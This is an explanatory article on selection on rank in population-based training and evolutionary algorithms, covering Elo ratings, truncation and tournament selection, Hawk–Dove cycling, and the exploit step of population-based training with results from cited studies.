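# Selection on rank in league training, population-based training and evolutionary algorithms

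## What it means to select on rank

Selection on rank is a way of training AI agents in groups. A trainer runs several agents at once, ranks them from best to worst, and uses the ranking to decide which ones to copy and which to discard. Only the order counts, so the trainer treats an agent that wins narrowly the same as one that wins by a wide margin. The idea comes from evolutionary algorithms, a family of search methods that borrow reproduction, mutation and selection from biology, and some of the best-known work on game-playing AI has used variants of it. It is harder to say whether selection on rank also produces agents that care about their rank, or that would hurt a rival to improve it.

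### Populations and their two loops

An agent is a program, usually a neural network, that observes a situation and acts in it. A population is a set of agents that a trainer develops together and compares. Populations can be small. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a team video game.

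Two processes run on such a population, a fast inner loop and a slower outer loop. The inner loop is the ordinary training of one agent. The agent acts and receives a reward (a number that scores how well it did), and a gradient method adjusts the network's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The outer loop periodically compares the agents and changes which ones are copied, what they train on, or whom they play.

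*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes its method as a "two-timescale learning system" for this reason. The outer loop overwrites a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one (the exploit step), then randomly alters the copy's hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that govern how the inner loop learns. This random alteration serves as mutation. Many evolutionary algorithms have no inner loop and improve the population only through copying and mutation.

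If the agents play each other, the kind of game also matters. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the players can gain or lose together. For example, two boats fishing the same lake can both have a good year, or together ruin the stock.

### Elo ratings

Trainers who need to rank agents that play each other mostly use Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a single number. If A's rating is a and B's rating is b, the predicted chance that A wins is

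P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings give a predicted score of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, P is the player's predicted score, and K sets the size of the step. With K at 32, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

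The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction, and the scale has no natural zero. The formula also makes the strong assumption that skill can be measured on a single scale. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample with three Go programs, two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival, Zen. The version with a value network (which judges positions) beat the version with a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. These results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, so they can't be described by giving each program a single rating. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

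An agent's win rate can also change when the population changes, even if the agent plays exactly as before. In a population of one rock, one paper and one scissors, each wins half its games. If a second scissors is added, rock beats two of its three opponents, so its win rate rises to 67%, while paper's drops to 33%. Balduzzi and colleagues warned that extra copies of an agent can inflate the Elo rating of whichever agents beat it, and that this can cause problems when Elo guides population-based training, because the outer loop copies agents.

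### Why the average win rate stays at 50%

Suppose the members of a population play only each other, in two-sided games where the winner gets one point or, in a draw, each side gets half. The average score is then always half a point per side per game, however well they play. Thirty beginners average 50%, and they will still average 50% after years of practice. One agent's win rate can rise only if another's falls. The Elo update has the same property, since every point the winner gains is taken from the loser.

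Selection on rank makes progress hard to see from results within the population. In *PyTAG* (2024), which trained agents to play tabletop games against earlier copies of themselves, the win rate at the card game Exploding Kittens stayed close to 50%. At tic-tac-toe it fell to nearly zero as the agents improved, because competent players draw. Counting each draw as half a win brings the figure back to 50%. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), which trained agents to play hide-and-seek, found reward ambiguous for much the same reason, because a flat curve can mean either that both sides are improving evenly or that both have stopped improving. It used a separate set of tests to tell which was happening. Biologists call improvement without relative gain the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

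To see progress, a trainer needs an outside opponent whose play does not change. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which describes the StarCraft program AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues rated their agents together with the game's built-in "Elite" bot and set that bot's Elo to 0. In the Capture the Flag study, Jaderberg and colleagues set a scripted bot, Bot 4, to 1000. The number is arbitrary, and the information comes from the games against the unchanging bot. For a different set of experiments, Vinyals and colleagues assigned 0 to a bot that never acts, and the Elite bot's rating on that scale is 603.

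Ratings from different projects aren't comparable. The AlphaStar formula uses e where the chess formula uses 10, so a 200-point gap implies a smaller advantage than it would in chess. *Impartial Games* (2022), a study of agents learning Nim, rates each new agent against its own predecessors and cautions that such ratings are valid only within the pool of agents that produced them.

An anchor can also be too weak to be much use. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), a simulated game of tag, the anchor is the untrained agent, which has a rating of 0. Once every later agent always beats it, the best-fitting rating gap is infinite, and the researchers had to add one imaginary draw for each pair of agents to keep the ratings finite. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) recommends a harder test, in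 which the agents play opponents from a separate run of the same experiment. Those opponents are strong, and the agents have had no chance to adapt to them.

An anchor helps people read the chart but need not affect selection. In Capture the Flag, the scripted bots played only in evaluation, and the ratings used to decide which agents to overwrite came from games among the 30 agents.

### Three things "relative standing" can mean

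People say that an agent "did better than the others" in at least three senses, and the incentives differ a good deal between them.

The simplest kind of ranking uses a fixed score, which no other member of the population can raise or lower. Suppose three image classifiers label the same held-out photographs and get 91%, 88% and 85% right. If the best one is deleted, the other two still score 88% and 85%. Population-based training works this way when it ranks networks by their performance on a validation set, as Jaderberg and colleagues did in the 2017 paper. A classifier can lose its place if a rival improves and overtakes it, but it can't make another classifier worse at labelling photographs, so it can move up only by labelling them better itself.

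When members can alter each other's scores, one can rise in rank by lowering a rival's score. Suppose two agents gather berries in the same field, and an outer loop copies whichever gathers more. One would gather 11 berries and the other 10. The second agent gives up the time it needs to gather one berry and tramples three of its rival's. It now finishes with 9 berries to its rival's 8, so it gets copied even though both have fewer than they would have had. If the agents were scored against a fixed standard, the trampling would only have wasted time. This example is invented and isn't evidence about real agents, but it shows what the scoring rule permits. Researchers in evolutionary computation make the same distinction. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) calls fitness "objective" when it is determined by an individual's own makeup and "subjective"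 when it depends on the other individuals, and notes that rising subjective fitness may not mean rising objective fitness. Elo ratings from games within a population are subjective in this sense.

Finally, the win or loss can itself be the training reward. AlphaStar's agents received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of each game. As with the berries, the result depends on the opponent, but here the inner loop uses it to change the weights of the agent that played. An agent could train like this for months, losing constantly, without being deleted. Rewarding an agent for winning and copying it for winning are separate mechanisms, and a method can use either or both.

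### Three questions to ask of a training method

Selection on rank, in the full sense, means copying or removing agents because of their place in a ranking. In Capture the Flag, ratings determined which agents survived. Two older methods also select on rank. Truncation selection copies from the top fraction of the ranking, and tournament selection draws a few members at random and copies the best of them. Ratings can also be used without this kind of selection. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains agents to play simulated badminton, uses them only to summarize results afterward, never as a reward. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026), the trainer uses ratings to pick the pool of opponents, which affects what the agents learn, but no agent replaces another. A system like AlphaStar's league also makes copies, called snapshots, which it freezes and keeps as opponents,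 but these learn nothing further and displace no other agent.

Any ranking lets an agent lower a rival's standing by overtaking it, but in some populations an agent can also act on a rival to make its score worse. The image classifiers can't do this, but the berry gatherers can. Agents in any head-to-head game can too, though only because winning there means making the opponent lose.

Selection on rank can build up a trait only if copies inherit it. When population-based training replaces one network with a copy of another, the copy inherits all the weights and any habit stored in them, useful or not. But an agent may have come first because it happened to meet weak opponents, and copying its weights does not pass on that advantage. A habit can also spread without copying if each agent learns it separately in the inner loop. The whole population may then end up with the habit even though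 selection on rank played no part.

The comparison with an evolving population of rivals applies only if all three answers are yes. If any answer is no, the method may still be harmful, but whatever the agents learn, they learn in some other way.

### Four traits that look alike

If a population comes out of training full of fierce competitors, an observer might be seeing any of four different things. The berry field helps to tell them apart.

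Skill at winning is just ability. An agent may gather berries faster than anyone and have no stake at all in who comes first.

Another agent chases its neighbours off a bush to get the berries, so it is competing as a means to something else. If the field had more berries than anyone could carry, the chasing should stop, because it would no longer get the agent anything.

An agent that wants rank for itself would still want it during the glut. We can test for this by offering an agent two fields. In the first it will gather 8 berries while its neighbours gather 10, and in the second it will gather 5 while they gather 3. The neighbours' harvests are the same whichever field it picks, so its choice doesn't hurt them. An agent that only wants berries will pick the first field. If an agent reliably picks the second, and has no other reason to prefer it, it is giving up three berries to rank above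 its neighbours.

Spite is behaviour that makes the actor lose something and others lose more, such as giving up one berry to trample three that others would have eaten. The definition doesn't depend on motive. An agent that wants rank may act spitefully when that is the easiest way to raise its rank, and may work harder when it isn't. An agent could also trample every bush it isn't using out of inherited habit, without tracking rank.

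Most of the famous experiments can't separate these traits because they used zero-sum games. Spite is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game because whatever one player loses, the other gains, so they can't both end up worse off. An agent that wants to be first and an agent that only wants the reward for winning will also both play to win. A high win rate at StarCraft is good evidence of skill, but testing for the other three traits requires a game in which both sides can lose.

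## Tournament and truncation selection in evolutionary algorithms

In each generation, an evolutionary algorithm scores every member of a population, chooses some of them as parents, and copies the parents with small random changes to form the next generation. Many versions also mix parts of two parents. There are several ways to choose the parents, and they differ in how much a narrow lead in score helps a member become one.

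### Choosing the parents

Fitness-proportionate selection, also called roulette-wheel selection, picks a parent for each place in the next generation. A member's chance of being picked is its score divided by the sum of everyone's scores. In a population of three with scores of 10, 30 and 60, the chances are 10%, 30% and 60%. The scores can't be negative, so a programmer may have to add a constant to all of them first.

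Tournament selection uses only comparisons. The program draws a few members at random, copies the one with the best score, and repeats this until the next generation is full. The number drawn each time is called the tournament size. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, also analysed a softer version with two contestants, in which the better one wins with a fixed probability p between ½ and 1. In a large population, the top member gets about 2p copies per generation, which is two if the better contestant always wins and 1.5 if it wins three times in four. Tournaments are easy to spread over many processors because they don't require sorting the whole population.

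Truncation selection sorts the population. One version replaces the whole population with two copies of each member of the top half, or five copies of each member of the top fifth. Another version overwrites the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth and leaves the rest unchanged. Population-based training uses this second version for its exploit step.

### Rescaling the scores

Tournament and truncation selection give the same result if the scores are rescaled in any way that preserves their order. The table shows each member's chance of being the parent of a given copy in a population of three. Each tournament has two contestants, which may be the same member drawn twice.

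| Scores | Fitness-proportionate | Tournament of two |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | 30%, 33%, 36% | 11%, 33%, 56% |
| 1010, 1011, 1012 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 11%, 33%, 56% |
| 10, 11, 1000 | 1%, 1%, 98% | 11%, 33%, 56% |

Under proportionate selection, adding 1,000 to every score gives all members nearly the same chance of being selected, and a single huge score lets one member take over almost at once. Neither change affects tournament selection when the ranking of the scores stays the same, because it uses only their order. Programmers like this because they rarely know what scale their scores should have. The drawback is that tournament selection ignores how large each lead is.

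Although selection on rank is unaffected by the scale of the agents' average scores, it still depends on how the programmer values each outcome that goes into them. Suppose one agent gets 5 points in each of two games, and another gets 0 and 9. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If the programmer squares the points from each game before averaging, the second agent leads by 40.5 to 25.

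### How strong the selection is

Researchers have several measures of how hard a method pushes. Selection intensity is the rise in the population's mean score from selection alone, before any mutation, divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how spread out they are):

I = (mean after selection − mean before) / standard deviation before

Loss of diversity is the share of members that leave no copies. *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* credits this measure to Tobias Blickle and Lothar Thiele. Takeover time is the number of generations the best member's copies need to fill the population under selection alone, without mutation.

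The figures below assume a large population with normally distributed scores, except that the takeover times are for 256 members, rounded up to whole generations.

| Method | Selection intensity | Loss of diversity | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament of 2 | 0.56 | 43% | 11 |
| Tournament of 3 | 0.85 | 50% | 7 |
| Tournament of 5 | 1.16 | 61% | 5 |
| Tournament of 10 | 1.54 | 73% | 4 |
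| Top 20% overwrites bottom 20% | 0.56 | 20% | 10 |
| Top 50%, two copies each | 0.80 | 50% | 8 |
| Top 20%, five copies each | 1.40 | 80% | 4 |
| Top 10%, ten copies each | 1.75 | 90% | 3 |

A tournament of two raises the mean score by the same amount as overwriting the bottom fifth, but it loses more than twice as many members. Most of this extra loss comes from chance in drawing parents. Even if the program picked every parent at random, regardless of score, about 37% of members would leave no copies.

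The takeover times for tournaments come from a short argument in Goldberg and Deb. Let Q be the share of the population that is worse than the best member. A tournament of size s copies one of these worse members only if all s contestants come from that group, which happens with probability Q^s. After t generations the share is therefore Q raised to the power s^t. If one member out of n starts as the best, takeover needs about

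t = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

generations. Doubling the population from 256 to 512 adds only about one generation to the takeover time for tournaments of two.

Proportionate selection is much slower. Its selection intensity is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, so a population with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 has an intensity of only 0.1. Goldberg and Deb derived a takeover time of about n ln n − 1 generations for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is roughly 1,400 generations for a population of 256. As copies of the best member spread, the average score rises towards the best score, so the best member's advantage shrinks as a fraction of the average. Selection on rank gives the best member the same advantage however close the other scores are.

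Fast takeover can spread unwanted traits, because a copy inherits everything about its parent. Goldberg and Deb warned that traits with little effect on the score can become universal by chance, or because an early winner happened to have them. Once every member has such a trait, selection can't remove it, and only a mutation can.

The rule for removing members also affects how fast the best member spreads. Goldberg and Deb examined Genitor, which adds one new member at a time and always removes the worst. Even if Genitor picked parents at random, the best member's share of the population would at first grow by a factor of about 2.7 in the time it takes to make as many copies as the population has members, compared with a factor of 2 for tournaments of two. Because Genitor also chooses parents by rank, its factor rises to about 7.4, and Goldberg and Deb suggested that growth this fast makes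 the population converge too early.

### When the other members affect the score

All of this assumes that members can't change each other's scores. If they can, it matters how the program sets the cut-off. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) distinguishes independent truncation, where members survive if they reach a fixed score, from dependent truncation, where a fixed proportion survives.

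In the berry field example, one agent can cut its rival's harvest from 11 to 8 by trampling, which also cuts its own from 10 to 9. If the trainer copies only the better agent, trampling gets the agent copied instead of its rival. With a pass mark of 9.5 berries, trampling makes the agent fail when it would have survived with 10. But with a mark of 8.5, trampling still helps the agent if the trainer fills empty places with copies of the survivors, because the rival is removed and the agent gets a second copy.

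Proportionate selection can also reward trampling, even though it doesn't use ranks. The agent's share of the total harvest rises from 10 out of 21 (48%) to 9 out of 17 (53%). Cutting the rival's harvest changes the total this much because there are only two agents, and it would barely change the total in a large population.

Hawk–Dove, a standard model of animals competing for food, shows how the choice of selection rule affects a whole population. In this example, the food is worth 4 points and an injury subtracts 8. When a hawk meets a dove, the dove backs away and the hawk takes all the food. Two doves share the food and get 2 points each. Two hawks fight until one is injured, so each has an even chance of +4 or −8 and averages −2.

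If a fraction p of the population are hawks, and everyone plays everyone, then

average for a hawk = 4 − 6p

average for a dove = 2 − 2p

Hawks and doves do equally well when p is ½. Hawks do better than doves when p is lower, because they mostly meet doves, and worse when it is higher, because they mostly meet each other. One might therefore expect selection to bring the population to an even mix.

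Now the program copies the top half twice, starting from 40% hawks. The hawks average 1.6 points and the doves 1.2, so every hawk ranks above every dove. The top half contains all the hawks (40% of the population) and enough doves to fill the remaining 10%, so the next generation is 80% hawks. The doves then score higher, so the top half contains all the doves (20%) and some hawks (30%), and the next generation is 60% hawks. The doves still score higher, and the following generation is 20% hawks. Then the hawks score higher again, their share doubles to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

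| Generation | Top half copied twice | Fitness-proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% hawks | 40% hawks |
| 1 | 80% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 44% |
| 3 | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 46% |

The right-hand column uses the same game with 3 points added to every payoff, so that none is negative. Near the even mix the hawks' lead is small, so proportionate selection takes small steps, and each generation closes a little under a quarter of the remaining gap to the even mix. Truncation takes the same large step whatever the size of the lead. When hawks make up 49.9% of the population, they lead the doves by 0.004 points, and the next generation is 99.8% hawks.

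The cycle also lowers the population's average score. Members average 1 point per game at the even mix but 0.8 over the four generations of the cycle, even though selection picks the better-scoring half every time.

### What Ficici, Melnik and Pollack found

The example illustrates a wider problem with selection on rank. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, compared selection methods in games like this one, where the equilibrium (a state in which no player can do better by switching) is a mix of two strategies. Proportionate selection can settle at such a mix, but none of the tournaments, linear ranking (which assigns copies in a straight line from best to worst) or truncation methods they tested reached it. Instead, the populations went to other fixed points with no justification in game theory, cycled,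 or behaved chaotically.

The one exception was Boltzmann selection, which makes a member's chance of reproducing grow exponentially with its score. It reached the mix when the selection pressure was low enough, and produced cycles or chaos when the pressure was higher. So to reach the mix, a selection method has to use the size of the scores and also respond only weakly to a small lead.

People often use coevolution, in which members of a population are tested against each other, to search for good strategies in a game. Ficici and colleagues concluded that many standard selection methods are unsuitable for this search if the solution is a mix of strategies. The selection method also matters when researchers use coevolution to model something else, because a detail of the selection code can change the behaviour of the whole model.

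*Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics* (Tiňo, Chong and Yao, 2012) examined a technical weakness in this work. Ficici and colleagues modelled infinite populations on a computer, which stores only a limited number of digits. In the Hawk–Dove example, truncation doubles the hawks' share whenever it is below one half and doubles the doves' share whenever the hawks' share is above one half. In binary, either doubling moves all the digits of the hawks' share one place to the left and drops the first. An ordinary program stores 40% as a binary fraction with about fifty digits, so after about fifty generations the digits run out and the share lands on exactly one half, where the two types tie and the formula leaves the mix unchanged. The population would appear to have settled down, although with exact arithmetic it cycles for ever.

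Tiňo and colleagues proved that under truncation, tournament and linear ranking selection, simulations of an infinite population can't be relied on to stay close to a true path of that population over long runs. The exact pattern of a simulated chaotic run therefore shouldn't be given much weight. The same proof means that the infinite model can't be trusted to represent a finite population, even a very large one. The finding that these selection methods fail to settle still holds, because it follows from the jump at the equilibrium, which can be checked by hand.

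The 40-80-60-20 cycle still occurs in a finite population of 100 agents, because every step gives a whole number. With ten agents it can break down. An agent normally doesn't play against itself, so each hawk faces one fewer hawk than each dove does. This helps the hawks slightly, so hawks and doves score equally when there are six hawks instead of five. The cycle then reaches a tie at its third value, and the next step depends on how the program breaks ties.

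### Noise, small tournaments and gentler cuts

Real scores are noisy, and noise can make the jump smaller. Suppose luck adds a random error to each agent's average score, drawn afresh every generation from a normal distribution. At 40% hawks, hawks lead by 0.4 points. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the top half is still mostly hawks, and they make up 72% of the next generation. If the standard deviation is 0.8, many lucky doves displace unlucky hawks from the top half, and hawks make up only 49% of the next generation. In this game, the even mix becomes stable under top-half truncation once the standard deviation of the error is above about 0.4. With that much noise, a small lead gives a hawk only a slightly better chance of being selected, much as it would under proportionate selection.

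Playing more games per agent therefore brings the jump back, because it makes the scores more accurate.

In experiments with a Hawk–Dove game, Fogel and colleagues started populations at the equilibrium of 7/12 hawks, or about 58%, and copied the top half. Without noise, the population immediately became all hawks. Ficici and Pollack explained in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies* that if hawks make up more than half the population and score even slightly higher than doves, they fill the whole top half, leaving no doves to copy. At the equilibrium, all scores tie, and a program without special handling for ties can produce the same result.

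In other runs, Fogel and colleagues made the payoffs noisy by picking a winner and a loser at random in each fight between hawks and each contest between doves. Populations of 60 and 600 fluctuated, either chaotically or in short-lived cycles. A population of 6,000 became all hawks. Ficici and Pollack suspected that the larger population behaved as if there were no noise because its agents played many more games, which brought their average payoffs close to the expected values. The noise kept the smaller populations from becoming all hawks, but it didn't restore the equilibrium.

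Fogel and colleagues had concluded that evolutionary game theory loses its predictive power in finite populations. Ficici and Pollack attributed most of this failure to truncation. In their own runs with proportionate selection, using between 60 and 900 agents over 2,000 generations, the average share of hawks was consistently a little below the predicted 58%, but within about a percentage point of it. The gap shrank as the population grew, and a sampling method less random than the roulette wheel removed most of the remaining error. Even proportionate selection with an ordinary roulette wheel has no permanent equilibrium in a finite population without mutation, because chance would eventually eliminate one of the two types.

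Smaller tournaments also reduce the jump, but they don't remove it. In the game with its equilibrium at 50% hawks, if the population starts just below that point, copying each member of the top half twice raises it to nearly 100% hawks, tournaments of three raise it to about 88%, and tournaments of two raise it to 75%. From 40% hawks, tournaments of two give 64%, 41%, 65% and 42% over the next four generations. Overwriting the bottom fifth with the top fifth from the same start makes the share alternate between 60% and 40% indefinitely.

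A trainer can shrink these swings further by overwriting fewer members. If the program replaces only the bottom 5%, a population that starts at 42% hawks goes to 47%, then 52%, and then alternates between those two values. That is close enough to the equilibrium for many purposes. Ficici and colleagues found that such populations do not settle at the equilibrium mix, but a trainer may care more about how far they stray from it.

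### Rank weights in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms that mostly work on lists of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. In the classic form, parents produce a larger number of offspring, and the best offspring become the next parents. When there are twice as many offspring as parents, this is the same rule as copying each member of the top half twice.

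Another form keeps one central list of numbers instead of a lasting population. The program makes many slightly altered versions of the list, scores them, and moves the centre towards the alterations that did well. If θ is the central list, εᵢ is the random alteration in version i, and α is the step size, the update is

θ_new = θ + α × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + wₙεₙ)

The weights w can come from the scores or from their order. Suppose five versions score 2, 3, 5, 8 and 900. If the program weights them by score, the last version determines nearly the whole update. If it uses evenly spaced rank weights, they get −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the update moves towards the two best versions and away from the two worst. The weights would be the same if the top score were 9. As in a tournament, the size of a lead has no effect, so one extreme score can't dominate.

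But the altered versions don't compete for survival. After each update, the program discards all of them, including the best, and keeps only their contributions to the average. If each is scored separately on the same task, none can affect another's score either. Rank weights make the update depend on order without making the versions compete, whether the numbers belong to a small robot controller or a large language model.

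### Programs that language models rewrite

An evolutionary algorithm can also use a language model to mutate programs. The algorithm picks a parent program, prompts the model to write a modified version, then runs and scores the result. The model's edits produce code that runs far more often than random edits to the text do. The algorithm can still pick parents by tournament, by truncation or in proportion to their scores, since none of these methods depends on where the mutations come from.

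How the programs get their scores matters more here than who writes them. If the goal is a faster sorting program, the algorithm can time every candidate on the same inputs and machine. This is a fixed test, like the photographs that the image classifiers had to label. A search for better solutions to a mathematical problem also has a fixed test if a checker grades each answer separately.

In the game Core War, programs share a simulated computer memory and each tries to make the others crash. If members of the population get their scores by fighting each other, playing the game means sabotaging other members. An algorithm can prevent this by testing every new program against the same frozen opponents. The candidates still learn to destroy other programs, but they can no longer lower each other's scores.

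## Population-based training and its exploit step

Population-based training addresses the problem that nobody knows the best hyperparameters before training starts. Random search, one remedy, trains perhaps forty networks, each with randomly chosen settings, and keeps the best network at the end. Much of the computing goes into networks that turn out badly, and each network's settings stay fixed throughout, although the best learning rate often changes during training. Jaderberg and colleagues kept the parallel runs, but partway through they could replace a weak network with a copy of a stronger one and continue training from there.

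### The loop that each worker runs

They called each member of the population a worker. Every worker repeats a loop with five parts:

1. Step: the worker updates its network's weights by gradient descent, using its current hyperparameters.
2. Eval: it measures how well the network performs. For game-playing agents, this was the average reward over the last 10 episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task).
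3. Ready: it checks whether it has trained for long enough since its last change. Game-playing agents waited between 1 million and 10 million steps, and translation networks waited 2,000.
4. Exploit: if it is ready, it compares itself with the population and either keeps its own network or overwrites it with a copy of a better one.
5. Explore: if it has just copied another worker, it changes the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and goes back to training.

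Each worker runs its own selection step, without a central program. It saves its score and weights to shared storage, checks the other workers' scores there, and uses them to determine whether to copy a stronger worker's weights. The stronger worker continues training as before.

The score from `eval` can differ from the quantity that `step` improves, so selection can favour behaviour that the inner loop doesn't reward. The translation experiment ranked networks by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Gradient descent usually can't improve BLEU directly, but the outer loop can select networks by it.

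A toy example from the same work shows why copying helps. The task is to bring two numbers, both starting at 0.9, down to zero, and the score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. Each of two workers can shrink only one of the numbers, so on its own it gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the better one's numbers every four steps, it can then shrink the number that the better one couldn't. With copying and small random changes of direction, the pair reached the best possible score, and most of the gain came from the copying.

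### Lamarckian inheritance

The exploit step copies both the weights and the hyperparameters. Unlike genes, which don't carry learned skills, the weights hold everything the original has learned, so the copy can play straight away. Researchers call an evolutionary algorithm Lamarckian if it passes on learning in this way, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

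The explore step randomly changes only the hyperparameters. Just after copying, a worker has the same weights as the one it copied, and their behaviour diverges only as each continues training.

### Three exploit rules

Jaderberg and colleagues used three different rules for deciding when a worker should copy.

Under the t-test rule, a worker picks another at random and compares their last 10 episode rewards using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would easily explain. If the other worker's average is m₂ and its own is m₁, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their rewards, the test calculates

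t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

The worker copies the other only if the other's average reward is higher and the difference passes a t-test. If both standard deviations are 20, t has to exceed about 2.1 at the usual 5% significance level, so the other worker needs a lead of about 19 points. If both were 10, a lead of about 9 would be enough. Because the size of the lead matters, the t-test rule isn't strictly selection on rank.

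Under truncation, a worker in the bottom 20% copies one chosen at random from the top 20%.

In a binary tournament, every worker picks one other at random and copies it if its score is higher, however small the lead.

As in the earlier comparison, truncation and the tournament raise the average score by the same amount but end different numbers of lineages. The figures below are calculated, not measured in experiments, and again assume a large population with normally distributed scores.

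| One round of | Rise in mean score | Lineages ended |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation, 20% | 0.56 standard deviations | 20% |
| Binary tournament | 0.564 standard deviations | 37% |

If scores are normally distributed, the top fifth of workers average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom fifth average 1.40 below it. Truncation replaces the bottom fifth with copies from the top fifth, which raises the replaced workers by 2.80 on average and the whole population by 0.56. In the tournament, every worker ends up with the better of two randomly chosen scores, which averages 1/√π, or 0.564, above the mean.

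On average, the tournament ends a fraction 1/e of lineages, or about 37%. A worker that scores higher than a fraction x of the population keeps its place if it draws a weaker worker, which has probability x. If it loses its place, its weights survive only if a weaker worker has drawn it, and the chance that none has is e^(−x). Its lineage therefore ends with probability (1 − x)e^(−x), which averages 1/e over the population. An ordinary tournament of two eliminates 43%, because no member is automatically entered in the contest for its own place.

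A worker ranked exactly in the middle has a 30% chance of disappearing from the population in one round of the tournament, but no chance under truncation.

Either rule can spread one lineage quickly. In a population of 40, truncation overwrites eight workers per round. If the ranking stayed fixed and copies scored the same as their originals, the best worker's lineage would grow on average from 1 worker to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 and then all 40 in about seven rounds. With the tournament, this would take about eight rounds. The translation workers had about 200 chances to copy during training, so there was time for many takeovers. In practice, rankings shift as the networks learn, so other lineages can catch up.

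### The 2017 results

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of task. For the games, they compared it with random search using the same number of workers. For translation and image generation, the baselines used carefully tuned learning-rate schedules.

| Task | Workers | Baseline | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels set in 3D worlds | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
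| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation, Inception score | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The Inception score automatically measures how recognisable and varied generated images are. The game figures are for the best agent in each population, averaged over levels or games.

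These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the gains were uneven. In one DeepMind Lab maze the score rose from 114 to 149, but in another level it fell from 39.0 to 36.7. In StarCraft II, the method raised the score in a combat mini-game from 95 to 125 but made no difference in one about collecting minerals and gas.

In the translation runs, the method also produced a learning-rate schedule much like the one engineers had tuned by hand. The rate started small, jumped a thousandfold and then decayed.

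### Which parts of the method matter

Population-based training did poorly with small populations. With 10 workers, it scored 1,511 on the Atari game Amidar, while random search scored 1,742. With 20 workers, it scored 2,454 to random search's 1,645, and with 80 workers, 3,018 to 2,055. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 workers were enough for consistent gains, and attributed the poor performance with 10 to a lack of diversity.

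*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* compared truncation with the binary tournament on image generation. Truncation reached an Inception score of 6.89 and the tournament 6.74. The gap was smaller, 6.80 to 6.77, on the related score that the workers were competing on. Truncation's smaller loss of lineages might explain its advantage, but the experiment didn't test this.

Another experiment separated the copying of weights from the copying of hyperparameters, using 20 workers on four DeepMind Lab levels.

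| Level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and hyperparameters beat random search on all four levels. Copying only weights beat random search on two levels and lost to it on two, so these results only weakly support the claim that spreading good weights helps by itself. Copying only hyperparameters can work badly because a setting that suits one network may not suit another at a different stage of training.

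Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for copying weights in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, with a program checking the answers. The table gives the eight models' average test accuracy late in training.

| Starting hyperparameters | Independent training | Copying only | Copying and random changes |
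|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 75.4% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Badly tuned | 40.9% | 70.1% | 76.4% |

With well-tuned settings, copying accounted for the whole gain. With bad settings, the independent models improved at first and then got much worse. Copying prevented most of this decline, and changing the hyperparameters recovered most of the rest.

The averages overstate the method's usefulness to someone who only needs one good model. With well-tuned settings, the best model in validation scored 78.0% on the test under independent training and 78.1% under the full method. Most of the improvement was among the weakest models, the worst of which rose from 73.0% to 77.0%.

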